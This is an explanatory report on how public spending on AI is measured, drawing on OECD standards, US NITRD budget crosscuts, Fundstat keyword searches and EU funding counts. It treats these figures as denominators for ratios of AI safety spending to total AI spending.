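# How much governments spend on AI: the estimates, and what they do to safety-to-capability ratios

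## What has to be decided before public AI spending can be added up

Governments pay for artificial intelligence (AI) when they fund university research, buy software for their own offices, build computing centres, train specialists and take stakes in companies. A small part of the money goes to AI safety, the work of testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour and finding ways to keep them reliable and under control. The safety ratio is public spending on AI safety divided by total public spending on AI, the denominator. It makes sense only if both numbers cover the same country and year.

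Most of the difficulty in calculating a government's safety ratio is in the denominator, its total AI spending. Published totals for a single country can differ by a factor of five, ten or even a hundred. A government that spends 50 million a year on safety has a safety ratio of 5 per cent if its AI total is 1 billion, and 0.5 per cent if the total is 10 billion. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets many statistical standards, attributes these differences to people mixing different kinds of figures. According to the OECD's *Measuring AI investment*, some reported numbers are actual expenditures while others are soft commitments or multi-year political plans, and some cover only research while others include military AI.

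### What counts as AI, and which activities count

A narrow count of AI spending includes only work on the core methods, such as machine learning, while a broad count also includes anything that uses them. A grant to design a new learning algorithm belongs in both, but a grant for a hospital to run an existing image classifier on its scans belongs only in the broad count.

Official definitions do little to settle what counts as AI. *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, from the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, collected several that statistical agencies already use. Korea's gives voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa as examples, Canada's requires some degree of autonomy, and Japan's covers anything that can learn, infer or judge through data analysis, which might include a good deal of ordinary statistical software.

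*A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures* (Colvin, Babou and colleagues, 2019) is a plan for comparing the two countries' AI spending, written by researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US non-profit corporation. The researchers did not choose a definition of AI and instead accepted anything labelled as AI. Many programmes with AI in the name also pay for robotics, chips or cloud computing. When the researchers could not estimate the AI share of such a programme, they allowed themselves to exclude all of it, though another analyst could just as easily include it.

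The total also depends on which activities are counted. The narrowest common choice is research and experimental development (R&D), for which nearly all countries follow the OECD's Frascati Manual. The current edition, *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new applications of it. To qualify, an activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

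The passage on software matters most for AI. A software project is R&D only if its completion depends on a scientific or technological advance, and using software for a new purpose is not an advance in itself. More efficient algorithms based on new techniques qualify, but business applications built with known methods do not. Tailoring a product to a customer does not qualify either, unless the work significantly improves the underlying program. A tax office that buys ten thousand chatbot licences is therefore spending money on AI but not on R&D.

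Beyond R&D lie four other kinds of spending that a compiler may or may not include:

- Procurement is what a government buys for its own use, such as the tax office's licences. The OECD admits such a purchase to R&D budgets only where the budget isolates an R&D component and the government pays specifically for it.
- Infrastructure is the equipment and buildings, such as a supercomputer. If the machine serves research, its purchase does count as R&D funding, and one large purchase can distort a whole year's figure.
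- Skills spending covers people, for instance the salary of a lecturer who teaches machine learning to undergraduates.
- Equity is a stake in a company, as when a ministry buys a tenth of a start-up.

In the OECD's *What gets measured gets managed*, R&D makes up only 13 per cent of the broad estimate of combined public and private AI investment in the European Union.

Energy statistics have had a similar split for years. The International Energy Agency publishes its own series on public energy research, which also includes demonstration projects and state-owned companies, and the OECD warns readers not to confuse it with the Frascati figures.

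### Whose money it is, and who reports it

"Public" can mean the central government alone, or it can include provinces, cities, the armed forces and state-owned firms. A count of central spending leaves out an AI institute opened by a city, and a count of civilian agencies' spending leaves out research on autonomous drones funded by an air force.

The OECD rules for government R&D budgets include spending by central and regional governments, and they include defence research. Countries may leave out local government where the sums are minor or the data unobtainable. State firms raise their money in the market, so the rules exclude their spending unless the government budget funds it. Colvin and colleagues left out China's state firms because they saw no way to determine how much of the firms' spending was really government spending, though they accepted that some of it might be.

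A statistician also has to choose whether to ask the funder, which pays for the work, or the performer, which carries it out. A ministry's grant to a university laboratory counts as government spending when sorted by funder and as higher-education spending when sorted by performer. Figures for R&D performed in the government sector therefore cover the work of government laboratories, including work that companies paid for, but not the ministry's grants to universities.

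The two methods give different totals even when both aim to measure government-funded research. Budget figures are available sooner, but performers often know better how much of the work was really R&D. Payments to contractors also include profit, which performers leave out. In an OECD example, a university receives a block grant of 100, of which the government allocates 30 on research criteria. The university can spend 40 on research one year and 20 the next. The funder reports 30 in both years, while the university reports 40 and then 20.

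Adding up the budgets of agencies that pay one another can count the same money twice. If a government institute has a budget of 10 million and outside clients pay for 3 million of its research, the OECD counts 7 million, because the other 3 million is already in the clients' budgets.

### From announcement to payment

Public money passes through stages, and a published figure can come from any of them. An announcement is a public promise. An appropriation is the legislature's vote to set money aside for a purpose. An obligation is an agency's legal commitment to pay a recipient, and an outlay is the payment itself. The OECD distinguishes seven stages, from the first forecasts to the payment. It suggests using final appropriations for final statistics but does not require this, and some countries report obligations or outlays instead. Figures from later stages can be lower because agencies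 do not always spend all the money the legislature has voted.

Contracts add another figure, the ceiling, which is the most an agency may buy under the agreement. In June 2025 the US Department of Defense announced an agreement with OpenAI for prototypes of advanced AI. The notice listed a value of $200 million and an obligation of $1,999,998 at the time of award. OpenAI called the $200 million a ceiling in a blog post that The Washington Times quoted.

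Many large Pentagon technology contracts run for years and guarantee only a small percentage of their headline value. Breaking Defense, in *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), contrasted the OpenAI agreement with these contracts, since its completion date was only a year away. That contrast now looks weaker. As of March 2026, the entry on HigherGov, a commercial site that tracks federal contracts, still showed $2.0 million in total obligations, and the end date had moved to June 2027. A total based on press releases would count this agreement at a hundred times the amount used in a total based on obligations.

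Comparisons can also go wrong when the sums cover different periods. In 2018 the Chinese city of Tianjin announced a fund of about $15 billion for its AI industry, and a news report compared it with US federal spending on AI research. Colvin and colleagues objected that the fund did not appear to be annual, limited to research, funded by the central government, or money actually spent. They also pointed out that China's companies and government together spent $260 billion on all R&D in 2017. If Tianjin spent the whole fund on research within a year, one city's spending on AI alone would equal roughly 6 per cent of that national total.

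To address this, they included a Chinese figure in the comparison only if it met four criteria: central government, AI, R&D and actual expenditure. They counted appropriated money as "actual" even if the government had not yet paid it out. They called money "planned" if it had yearly budgets but no appropriation, and "aspirational" if it had neither.

### Net cost and exchange rates

Governments get some of their money back, so gross and net spending differ. A government that lends 100 million to a chip designer and expects to lose 20 million has spent 100 million gross and 20 million net. The OECD counts only the expected loss on a loan. It excludes equity from R&D budgets because the government receives an asset in return. That exclusion alone would leave out most of what China's guidance funds do, since they are state-backed funds that buy stakes in firms.

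Tax relief is also excluded, and the OECD asks countries to report it separately. A company that deducts part of its AI researchers' salaries from its tax bill receives public support that won't appear in any list of grants, even though it costs the government as much as a grant of the same size.

International comparisons also need a common currency. Tianjin's target was 100 billion yuan. Reuters converted this to $16 billion in the report that Colvin and colleagues cite, while Colvin and colleagues got closer to $15 billion using the OECD's exchange rate for 2017. Converting at purchasing power parity, the rate at which the same basket of goods costs the same in two countries, can change a figure much more. For example, if the market rate were 7 yuan to the dollar and the parity rate were 3.5, a programme of 7 billion yuan would be worth $1 billion at the market rate and $2 billion at parity.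 Parity is better for converting researchers' salaries and the market rate is better for imported processors, so neither is obviously right for a programme that pays for both.

The exchange rate cancels out in a single country's safety-to-capability ratio, as long as both figures use the same rate. It matters when comparing the size of two countries' budgets or adding several countries' budgets together.

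### One programme, five totals

An invented case shows how the choices combine. A government announces a 10 billion AI programme over five years and expects private partners to supply half. The public share is 5 billion, or 1 billion a year. New programmes start slowly because agencies have to hire staff and run competitions, so in the first year they sign agreements worth 600 million and pay out 300 million. That year the government spends 30 million on AI safety.

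| Figure used as the total | Amount (millions) | 30 million of safety spending as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | 10,000 | 0.3% |
| Five-year public share | 5,000 | 0.6% |
| Annual public commitment | 1,000 | 3% |
| First-year obligations | 600 | 5% |
| First-year outlays | 300 | 10% |

The top two rows are errors, since they divide one year of safety spending by five years of everything else. The other three are defensible if the 30 million comes from the same stage as the spending it is divided by. It should be divided by outlays only if the government has already paid it. If it is a budget that a minister has only promised to a safety institute, dividing it by outlays makes the government look far more careful than it is.

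If 100 million of the outlays in the bottom row were loans and the government expected 80 million back, the net total would fall to 220 million and the share would rise to nearly 14 per cent.

### AI in the national accounts

Official statistics may one day supply a common figure. The System of National Accounts is the international rulebook that statistical offices use to calculate gross domestic product and investment. Its 2008 edition does not mention AI, as the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts pointed out, and it counts AI spending under software and databases without listing it separately. The March 2025 revision names AI as an asset for the first time. The UN Economic and Social Council passed a resolution on the revision that June (*System of National Accounts 2025*, 2025).

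The new entry for AI is narrow. A late draft of the relevant chapter, the United Nations' *Digitalisation*, classifies AI as a special type of software and encourages but does not require statistical offices to report it on its own line. A drone or robot that contains AI still counts as equipment. Training data is generally recorded under data, and cloud computing is mostly a running cost rather than an investment. *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts* (Strassner, 2024) explains that AI is valued at its market price if an organisation buys it and at cost if the organisation builds it for itself. A government could therefore spend heavily on processors, drones and cloud services and show very little on the AI line.

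The accounts also won't match Frascati statistics. The SNA treats R&D as an asset that a country can import and export, while the Frascati Manual measures research performed within the country. The two measures can differ widely, as they do in Ireland, where multinational firms move intellectual property in and out. The OECD's *Investment* puts R&D investment across Ireland's whole economy in 2023 at 11.4 per cent of GDP by the SNA and 1.5 per cent by Frascati.

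Harper and Bese Goksu (2025), in *Strategy for Implementing 2025 SNA and BPM7*, set 2029 to 2030 as the target for countries to adopt the standard, with EU members likely to begin in 2029. Sanchez-Munez (2026), in *Implementing the updated 2025 SNA / BPM7*, presented the same window for the International Monetary Fund in January 2026. The OECD does not expect to have data for enough countries to make comparisons before about 2030, and says there is still no standard definition of AI investment. Coyle and Poquiz, in *Making AI Count*, warn that such investment will remain difficult to value even with AI included in the standard. Some countries may publish trial figures earlier. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has already done so for data, another asset that the revision adds, in *Toward Economics Statistics On: Own-Account Data and Databases Assets for 1997–2024*.

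### The kinds of evidence available now

Until those accounts appear, estimates of public AI spending rely on other sources. Some governments ask their agencies how much they spend on AI research and publish the answers. Colvin and colleagues considered the US figures the best data on federal AI spending. Those figures come from the White House budget office and a federal programme that coordinates computing research.

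Researchers outside government often estimate AI spending from the bottom up, by adding together the individual AI grants, contracts or investments they can find. They search project descriptions for AI terms or work through procurement records, so they miss any AI spending that isn't labelled as AI in those sources.

A top-down estimate starts with a large aggregate, such as all spending on R&D or computer equipment, and multiplies it by an assumed AI share, called the AI intensity coefficient. A common coefficient is the number of AI patents divided by the number of all patents. This method includes spending that isn't labelled as AI, but its accuracy depends on how closely AI's share of patents matches its share of spending. For China, where public budgets leave much unclear, analysts combine partial top-down and bottom-up evidence and treat government guidance funds separately.

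## What governments report about their own AI research budgets

The US Congress funds agencies and their programmes, and AI research is spread across many of them, so Congress votes no single sum for it. To get a total, the government asks each agency to decide how much of its budget pays for AI research and report the figure. Budget officials call the result a crosscut.

The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which coordinates US federal research on computing, collects agencies' figures for their AI research budgets. It began doing so with the budget for fiscal 2020 (October 2019 to September 2020), after an executive order required a standard way of counting AI research. Its latest report is the *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026).

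### How an agency decides what is AI

NITRD divides computing research into 12 categories, such as robotics, cybersecurity and AI. Agencies first report their budgets by category, and whatever they put under AI is "core AI". They then report how much of each of the other 11 categories also advances AI. The published AI total is the sum of the two.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, reported $52.6 million for robotics in fiscal 2024 and counted half of it, $26.3 million, as AI. The robotics figure still includes that half, so adding the AI total to the totals for other categories would count some money twice.

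Work counts as core AI if AI is its main emphasis. NITRD (2024) lists machine learning, general methods for machine vision and chips optimised for neural networks as core AI. It puts robots, data management and general brain-inspired computing in other categories, and agencies report only the AI part of that work.

Agencies apply this test very differently. In fiscal 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) classified all $47 million of its AI research as core AI. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research, classified 77 per cent of its $1.27 billion as outside the core. Although both agencies do medical research, a total limited to core AI would include all of the VA's AI research spending but less than a quarter of NIH's.

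NIH and NSF together account for more than half of the fiscal 2024 total. The crosscut covers only R&D, so it leaves out the software that agencies buy for their own offices. It does include some hardware, because one category covers buying and running supercomputers for research. Agencies counted $205 million of the spending in that category as AI in fiscal 2024.

### The totals from fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2027

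The table gives the main points in the series, in millions of dollars. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Fiscal year and stage | Core AI | AI in other categories | Total | Defence included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 request | 654 | 319 | 974 | No |
| 2021 request | 912 | 591 | 1,503 | No |
| 2023 actual | 1,914 | 1,208 | 3,122 | Yes |
| 2024 request | about 1,900 | about 1,200 | about 3,100 | Yes |
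| 2024 enacted | 1,789 | 1,189 | 2,978 | Yes |
| 2024 actual | 2,237 | 1,674 | 3,911 | Yes |
| 2025 request | 1,955 | 1,362 | 3,316 | Yes |
| 2025 estimate | 2,357 | 1,834 | 4,191 | Yes |
| 2026 request | 1,834 | 989 | 2,823 | Yes |

The first row comes from NITRD (2019) and the second from NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*, where NITRD warns that the figures are comparable only with its other AI figures. ExecutiveGov (2024), a trade news site, reported the split of the fiscal 2024 request.

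Some of the growth comes from a change in what the total covers. The total doubles between the fiscal 2021 request and the fiscal 2023 actual figure, but the later figure includes $651 million from the Defense Department and its research agency DARPA, which the earlier one left out. Excluding defence, the request a little more than doubled, from $974 million in fiscal 2020 to about $2.2 billion in fiscal 2026, while the published totals nearly tripled.

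The stage of the budget matters about as much. A request is what the president asks for, and an enacted figure is what agencies expect to spend on AI after Congress has voted their budgets. NITRD's "actual" figures are final budget authority (the legal permission to commit money), not outlays.

The actual figure for fiscal 2024 was 31 per cent above the enacted one. NITRD says actual figures tend to exceed requests in high-priority fields because agencies receive and fund more proposals in them. This is plausible for an agency like NSF, which can't know how many of next year's applicants will propose AI projects. A safety programme of $30 million would have been 1.0 per cent of the enacted total for fiscal 2024 and 0.8 per cent of the actual one.

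The fiscal 2026 request for AI R&D, $2.8 billion, is 33 per cent below the estimate for fiscal 2025 but only 15 per cent below the fiscal 2025 request. The second comparison is fairer because both numbers are requests. AI was about 1.6 per cent of the whole federal R&D request for fiscal 2026, which the Congressional Research Service put at $181.4 billion.

NITRD does not appear to have published a crosscut for fiscal 2027 yet. The fiscal 2026 edition came out a year after the budget it describes, so the next one may be some way off. The White House released an outline of the fiscal 2027 budget in April 2026, without full programme detail. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes sharp research cuts in the proposal. According to the trade magazine R&D World, it would cut NSF by 55 per cent, NIH by $5 billion and the Energy Department's science office by $1.1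 billion, while protecting that office's AI work. NSF and NIH supply so much of the crosscut that the AI total could fall again, even though AI is a stated priority.

### Defence

The first two editions of the crosscut left out the Defense Department and DARPA because their AI budgets were "not publicly available". Other sources give very different figures for defence spending. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, said in September 2019 that defence investments in AI came to nearly $1 billion, according to Federal Budget IQ (2019). His figure covered DARPA, the Joint AI Center, a military AI programme called Project Maven, and others. Bloomberg Government, a data and news service, counted about $4 billion at the Defense Department for fiscal 2020.

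Civilian agencies requested $974 million for AI that year, so defence made up either about half or about four fifths of federal AI spending, depending on which defence estimate is used. MIT Technology Review reported that most of the planned AI budget for fiscal 2020 was for defence, which fits the larger estimate better. A likely reason for the gap is that the smaller estimate covers only programmes known for AI, while the larger also covers programmes that include some AI.

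NITRD now publishes defence figures. The 2024 edition lists fiscal 2024 enacted budgets of $135 million for the Department of the Air Force, $115 million for the Army, $73 million for the Navy and $347 million for DARPA. In the newest edition, defence including DARPA comes to $806 million for fiscal 2024, $855 million for fiscal 2025 and $636 million in the fiscal 2026 request.

All three are below the figure Kratsios gave in 2019. Military AI research is unlikely to have shrunk over those years, so NITRD is probably counting less than he was.

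Some of what is missing can be identified:

- The National Security Agency and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, both take part in NITRD, but neither has a line in the budget tables.
- The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which made the OpenAI agreement, has no line either. Its money could be inside the figure for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, but that figure was only $22 million in fiscal 2024 enacted budgets.
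- DARPA reported $677 million of electronics research and $185 million of cybersecurity research for fiscal 2024 and counted none of it as AI.

Classified programmes can't appear in a public table. A drone programme that develops its own navigation software may describe the whole project as aircraft development, so nobody reading the budget would find the AI.

The NITRD crosscut also leaves out procurement, which could soon be its largest omission. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon has requested $4.2 billion in procurement funding for a programme called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*. The programme had no money in fiscal 2025 or 2026. The request is more than five times what NITRD recorded for all defence AI research in fiscal 2024.

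NITRD still describes the series on its website as "nondefense", although the agencies listed on the same page include the Army, the Navy and DARPA. Anyone who relies on this label and adds a separate estimate for defence will count several hundred million dollars twice.

### Other governments

Official figures from elsewhere mostly measure different things. The European Commission's best-known figure is a target, set in its 2021 Coordinated Plan on AI, to invest €1 billion a year through Horizon Europe, which funds research, and Digital Europe, which also pays for putting technology into use. The target excludes member states' national budgets.

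The United Kingdom's National AI Strategy, also from 2021, reported a total of more than £2.3 billion since 2014 for a range of AI initiatives. Canada announces funding by programme. Its Pan-Canadian AI Strategy began with C$125 million in 2017, and the 2021 budget added up to C$443.8 million over ten years. The second sum averages about C$44 million a year, but it covers only that strategy, not all the AI research that Canada's granting councils fund.

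South Korea's government proposed about 10.1 trillion won for AI in 2026, roughly three times the 3.3 trillion of the year before. That total includes money for buying processors and helping industry adopt AI, so it is far broader than NITRD's. Japan's method is probably the closest to the American one, because its Cabinet Office collects AI-related budget lines from the ministries, though that category is still broader than AI research.

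None of these figures is directly comparable with the US crosscut. A comparison would require the amounts the Commission actually committed each year, excluding deployment, a yearly breakdown of the British figure, and the research portion of the Korean one. Even then, each government would be using its own definition of AI.

### How far to trust self-reported figures

The argument for the crosscut is that agencies know their own programmes. An Energy Department programme manager can say what a grant pays for even if AI does not appear in the public summary.

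But the manager has no precise rule to apply. Colvin and colleagues knew of only one official US definition of AI, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, and they considered it too abstract to apply consistently.

An agency's reported AI spending can change a lot depending on how it sorts its research. In 2019, NIH estimated its core AI research for that fiscal year at $236.7 million. A year later, NITRD (2020) gave the actual figure as $52.0 million. Between the same two editions, NIH's figure for robotics research in fiscal 2019 fell from $280 million to $15 million, and its figure for research on large-scale data rose from $31 million to $500 million. NIH can hardly have redirected that much research after the fact, so it must have moved existing work from one category to another.

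In the more recent NIH figures, AI's share of large-scale data research is also oddly constant. It is 30.5 per cent in each of the three years covered by the 2024 edition, and 40.3 per cent in each of three years in the 2026 edition. NIH's other large categories have constant shares too. NIH seems to work out an AI share once and multiply each year's budget by it, which would make this part of the crosscut a top-down estimate with its own AI intensity coefficient.

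The higher share may well be more accurate, but it adds about $130 million to the fiscal 2024 total from this one category without any new research. Using a share also explains why NIH's AI figure falls by 41 per cent in the fiscal 2026 request, the same percentage as its computing research as a whole. That drop could appear even if NIH did not single out AI for cuts.

The reports also contain ordinary mistakes. NITRD's 2024 edition attributes part of a $37.8 million rise in defence communications research to a reporting oversight by the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The same edition lists the Food and Drug Administration's supplemental AI money as $47.5 million for fiscal 2023 and $4.9 million for fiscal 2024, while the 2026 edition lists the same amounts for fiscal 2024 and 2025. Either the agency received identical sums twice or one edition has the wrong years, in which case a series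 that joins the two editions could count the money twice.

Agencies also have incentives to report more spending on AI. With its fiscal 2021 budget, the White House promised to double civilian research on AI and quantum information science by 2022. An agency could help meet that promise by funding more AI research or by counting more of its existing research as AI. In a memorandum on research priorities for fiscal 2027, the White House (2025) again listed AI among the fields that agencies should favour. The same government is cutting most other science, so a project has a better chance of surviving if it is labelled as AI in the budget. There is no direct evidence that agencies have inflated their figures for this reason, but the crosscut would allow it, and outsiders could not easily detect it.

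NITRD has renamed its AI working group "Super Intelligence R&D", so anyone who searches future budget documents only for "artificial intelligence" may miss part of the series.

The crosscut provides a denominator for a safety ratio but almost no information for the numerator. The 2026 edition describes research on making AI systems interpretable, controllable and steerable as one focus of the AI category, but gives no amount for it. The 2024 edition includes a few relevant details, such as a requested increase of $30 million for the nuclear security agency to start building computing infrastructure for testing AI systems for dangerous uses.

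## Finding AI research by searching the text of funded projects

Many public research funders keep a database that briefly describes each project they fund. Searching those descriptions for AI terms gives a bottom-up estimate of AI spending that doesn't depend on how each agency sorts its budget.

In *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*, Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues (2021) searched the text of projects funded by eight countries and the European Union to find AI research. Their study was a proof of concept for Fundstat, an OECD initiative to analyse government research funding project by project.

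### How the Fundstat search works

The study covered 13 funding databases. Two each came from the United States (NIH and NSF), Canada, the United Kingdom and Japan, and one each from Australia, France, the Netherlands and Spain. The other was CORDIS, which lists projects under the EU's research programmes.

Some funding agencies do not publish their project data. The OECD can write the search code for these agencies to run, so the confidential project descriptions never leave the agency.

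OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*, a summary by members of the project team, explains how they chose the search terms:

1. They merged two existing lists of AI terms, one from NIH's index of medical subjects and one from an earlier research paper.
2. They used a standard program, word2vec, to turn each term into a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers.
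3. They did the same for the words in a collection of AI journals. Any word whose numbers came close to those of a listed term became a candidate for the list.
4. They removed candidates that were too ambiguous.
5. They repeated the search and the pruning on the funding databases, to pick up terms that appear in project descriptions.
6. They divided the final list into core terms, which clearly refer to AI, and non-core terms, which can mean something else.

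A project counts as AI-related if its abstract contains one core term or two non-core terms. "Machine learning" and "computer vision" are core terms. "Neural network" is non-core because it can also refer to cells in a brain, so a neuroscience project does not count just because its abstract uses the phrase.

The list is based on a broad definition, which includes projects that develop AI tools and projects that use existing tools to contribute something new to another field, such as medicine.

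The text search counts either all of a project's funding as AI spending or none of it, regardless of how much of the project is AI. Suppose a hospital gets 4 million for a clinical trial and spends a tenth of it on software that reads scans. The trial adds the full 4 million to the total if "machine learning" appears in the abstract, and nothing if no listed term appears.

### What the search found

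AI-related funding across the 13 databases rose from $207 million in 2001 to nearly $3.6 billion in 2019. Science|Business' *EU, NIH, NSF are the world's largest public funders of artificial intelligence* (2021) notes that these figures are in current dollars, so some of the rise is inflation.

Some of the growth also comes from databases that do not cover the whole period. Without the four of the 13 databases that lacked enough data for a long comparison, funding rose from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018, or about 15 per cent a year. The full series grew by about 17 per cent a year, so the gaps in coverage don't seem to have created the trend.

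The EU programmes, NIH and NSF were the three largest funders. EU funding doubled between 2018 and 2019, which put the EU in first place. Over the whole period, however, NIH and NSF accounted for more than three quarters of the AI funding the study found, according to the OECD. ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank, used the same study to put the two agencies' funding at $100 million in 2001 and $1.6 billion in 2019. Each amount is less than half of the total for its year, so the OECD and ITIF figures are consistent only if the two agencies' share was far higher in the years between.

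The ranking changes if AI is measured as a share of each funder's research budget. NSF, the UK research councils, the Dutch Research Council and Innovate UK (which funds research in companies) each put 10 to 15 per cent of their 2019 research funding into AI projects.

The $1.6 billion for NIH and NSF is far more than the $974 million that the first US crosscut reported for all civilian agencies in the fiscal 2020 request. The figures cover different years, and one counts grants while the other counts requested funds, but that can't explain so large a gap. The breadth of the search probably explains more of it, because the search counts whole projects, while the crosscut often counts only the AI part. A $30 million safety programme would have been 3.1 per cent of the crosscut total and 1.9 per cent of the Fundstat total for the two agencies.

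A narrower list of terms would also reduce some funders' totals much more than others'. The project team grouped the AI projects by topic and found that six of the 13 funders mostly supported particular techniques or fields, such as computer vision, while the others mostly supported applications. If the terms matched only work on AI methods, a medical funder could lose most of its total while a computer science funder kept nearly all of it.

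### What a project database leaves out

Governments also pay for AI research through block grants, lump sums that universities divide up themselves. A professor who studies machine learning on an ordinary university salary may never appear in a project database. Countries that fund universities mainly through block grants will therefore seem to spend less on AI than countries that make researchers compete for project money, even if they support the same amount of work.

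Most defence research is missing too. ITIF credits DARPA, along with NIH and NSF, with spurring essential AI innovations, but neither DARPA nor the US Energy Department is among the 13 funders. Germany and South Korea have no national funder in the study.

China is also absent, although the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, has searched Chinese grants by keyword. Project databases also omit most government contracts, which is one reason the Stanford AI Index uses award records instead.

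### Passing mentions and missing words

A keyword search wrongly includes projects that only mention AI, such as a study of soil bacteria whose abstract says the data could one day be useful for machine learning. It also misses AI work that researchers describe in other words. For example, a team that trains a program to spot faults in railway track might write only about "automated inspection".

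The two errors push the total in opposite directions, but they do not reliably cancel out. Let *N* be all the money in a database and *A* the part that really pays for AI projects. If the search catches a share *r* of the AI money and wrongly includes a share *f* of the rest, then:

measured total = *r* × *A* + *f* × (*N* − *A*)

Suppose an agency has a budget of 1,000 million and spends 100 million of it on AI. A search that catches 80 per cent of the AI money and wrongly includes 5 per cent of the rest gives a fairly good estimate, 80 + 45 = 125 million. But if the agency spends only 20 million on AI, the same search gives 16 + 49 = 65 million, more than three times the true amount.

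The search overstates AI spending most at agencies and in years with little AI funding. In this example, AI funding grows fivefold, from 20 to 100 million, but the total the search finds less than doubles.

AI's growing popularity can have the opposite effect, because it gives applicants more reason to mention AI, which raises *f*. Some of the growth that Fundstat measured could be a change in how people write abstracts. It is hard to tell which effect was larger without checking a sample of projects from each period by hand.

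The terms people use for AI research also change over time. In *From Frameworks to Factories*, a study of EU funding for AI, Warso and Keseru (2026) note that people used to label this work by method, such as "machine learning" or "computer vision", but have increasingly called it "AI" since the early 2020s. A list of search terms that worked well on abstracts from 2015 may work badly on abstracts from 2026, and revising the list makes the new figures harder to compare with the old ones.

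Studies of patents face the same problem. In *Can Public R&D Drive AI Innovation?*, Evgenidis, Fasianos and Papapanagiotou (2025) decided against keyword searches, which need long lists of synonyms and adapt poorly to new terms. They sorted about 2,000 patents by hand into AI and non-AI, then trained a program to classify the rest by the words they contain.

This removes the need for a list, but makes the result depend on the examples. About half of the AI patents in the training set were about computer vision, so the program had fewer examples of other kinds of AI to learn from. The three most informative words were "method", "data" and "image", which also appear in many patents unrelated to AI.

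### What the OECD has done with Fundstat since

The OECD has kept using the database, mostly to study subjects other than AI. Aristodemou, Galindo-Rueda and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring governments' R&D funding response to COVID-19*, used it to study pandemic research. Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals*, trained a classifier on researchers' own judgements of how their work relates to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, then applied it to the Fundstat projects.

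A classifier like that could probably be retrained to find AI research, but the OECD does not seem to have published a new AI series from Fundstat. In June 2026 Warso and Keseru were still citing the 2021 study as the example of this approach. The OECD's newer work on AI investment starts from economic statistics rather than project texts. The OECD is considering updating those estimates to 2024 and 2025 and extending them beyond the EU.

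The Fundstat totals end in 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT, so dividing a current safety budget by them would give a misleading ratio.

### Three counts of EU money

The EU's research programmes are a good test of the method because several groups have searched much the same projects. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, examined the framework programmes, the multi-year schemes that fund most EU research. According to The Living Library's *How public money is shaping the future of AI*, Eticas found that they put €10 billion into AI between 2014 and 2020, or about €1.4 billion a year. This was 13.4 per cent of the available funding.

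It is tempting to check this against Fundstat, which covers the same programmes. A rough limit is possible. In 2019 the 11 funders other than NIH and NSF had about $2 billion between them, and the EU's part had just doubled, so the EU figure for 2018 can't have been much above $1 billion. That is lower than the Eticas average, but it doesn't show that either count is wrong:

- Fundstat gives dollar amounts for single years and stops in 2019. Eticas gives a euro total for a seven-year programme that ran through 2020. If EU funding for AI was rising as fast as Fundstat suggests, the missing year could be the largest.
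- A multi-year grant can go into the year it starts or be spread over its life. The choice hardly affects a seven-year total but can move a single year a lot.
- Fundstat searched the abstracts of funded projects. Many of Eticas's findings, as the European AI & Society Fund's *How Public Money is Shaping the Future Direction of AI* presents them, concern calls for proposals, the notices that invite researchers to apply. A call that mentions AI may fund projects that barely use it, and an AI project can win money under a call that never mentions it.

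The fund, which commissioned the research, says Eticas has published its dataset, so someone could run the Fundstat search terms on the same projects and see how much of the difference comes from the choice of terms.

A third count is closer to Eticas's in period and currency. *EU-funded investment in Artificial Intelligence and regional specialization* (Marques Santos, Molica and Torrecilla Salinas, 2024) searched project titles and descriptions for terms from a European Commission report on the definition of AI, and found just under €8 billion for 2014 to 2020.

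Their total ought to be higher than Eticas's because it adds cohesion funds, the EU's money for regional development, to the Horizon 2020 research programme. Cohesion funds also pay for putting AI to use and for training, so part of the €8 billion isn't research. The effect shows in the national figures, where Poland, a large recipient of cohesion money, has €1,375 million to Germany's €971 million.

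The total is lower anyway, partly because it covers only the 27 current member states. That leaves out the United Kingdom, which was among the three largest recipients in the Eticas data. The lists of terms probably account for some of the remaining gap, but the published totals don't show how much.

Counts by individual EU agencies are much smaller because each covers only its own projects. The European Research Executive Agency's *Why AI matters* reports over €1.7 billion for more than 1,200 projects that focus on AI or use AI tools. EU-Büro's *More than €2 billion for AI research since 2007* reports that the European Research Council, which funds basic research, identified 1,048 AI projects worth more than €2 billion.

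The European Court of Auditors (2024) reported that the Commission had aimed to raise EU funding for AI to a total of €1.5 billion over 2018–2020, a target even lower than the estimates from text searches.

| Source | Money covered | Period | Total (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eticas | Framework programmes | 2014–2020 | 10 |
| Marques Santos and colleagues | Horizon 2020 and cohesion funds, 27 countries | 2014–2020 | 8 |
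| European Research Executive Agency | Its own projects | Since 2014 | More than 1.7 |
| European Research Council | Its own projects | Since 2007 | More than 2 |
| European Commission | Target for EU funding of AI | 2018–2020 | 1.5 |

A hypothetical safety budget of €20 million a year would be 1.4 per cent of the Eticas annual average, 1.8 per cent of the annual average from Marques Santos and colleagues, and 4 per cent of the Commission's target.

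Outsiders would have less need to guess from the text which projects involve AI if the Commission labelled them when it funded them, but Warso and Keseru found no consistent labelling across EU programmes. According to EDRi's *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?*, the auditors raised the problem in 2024, but the Commission rejected their recommendation.

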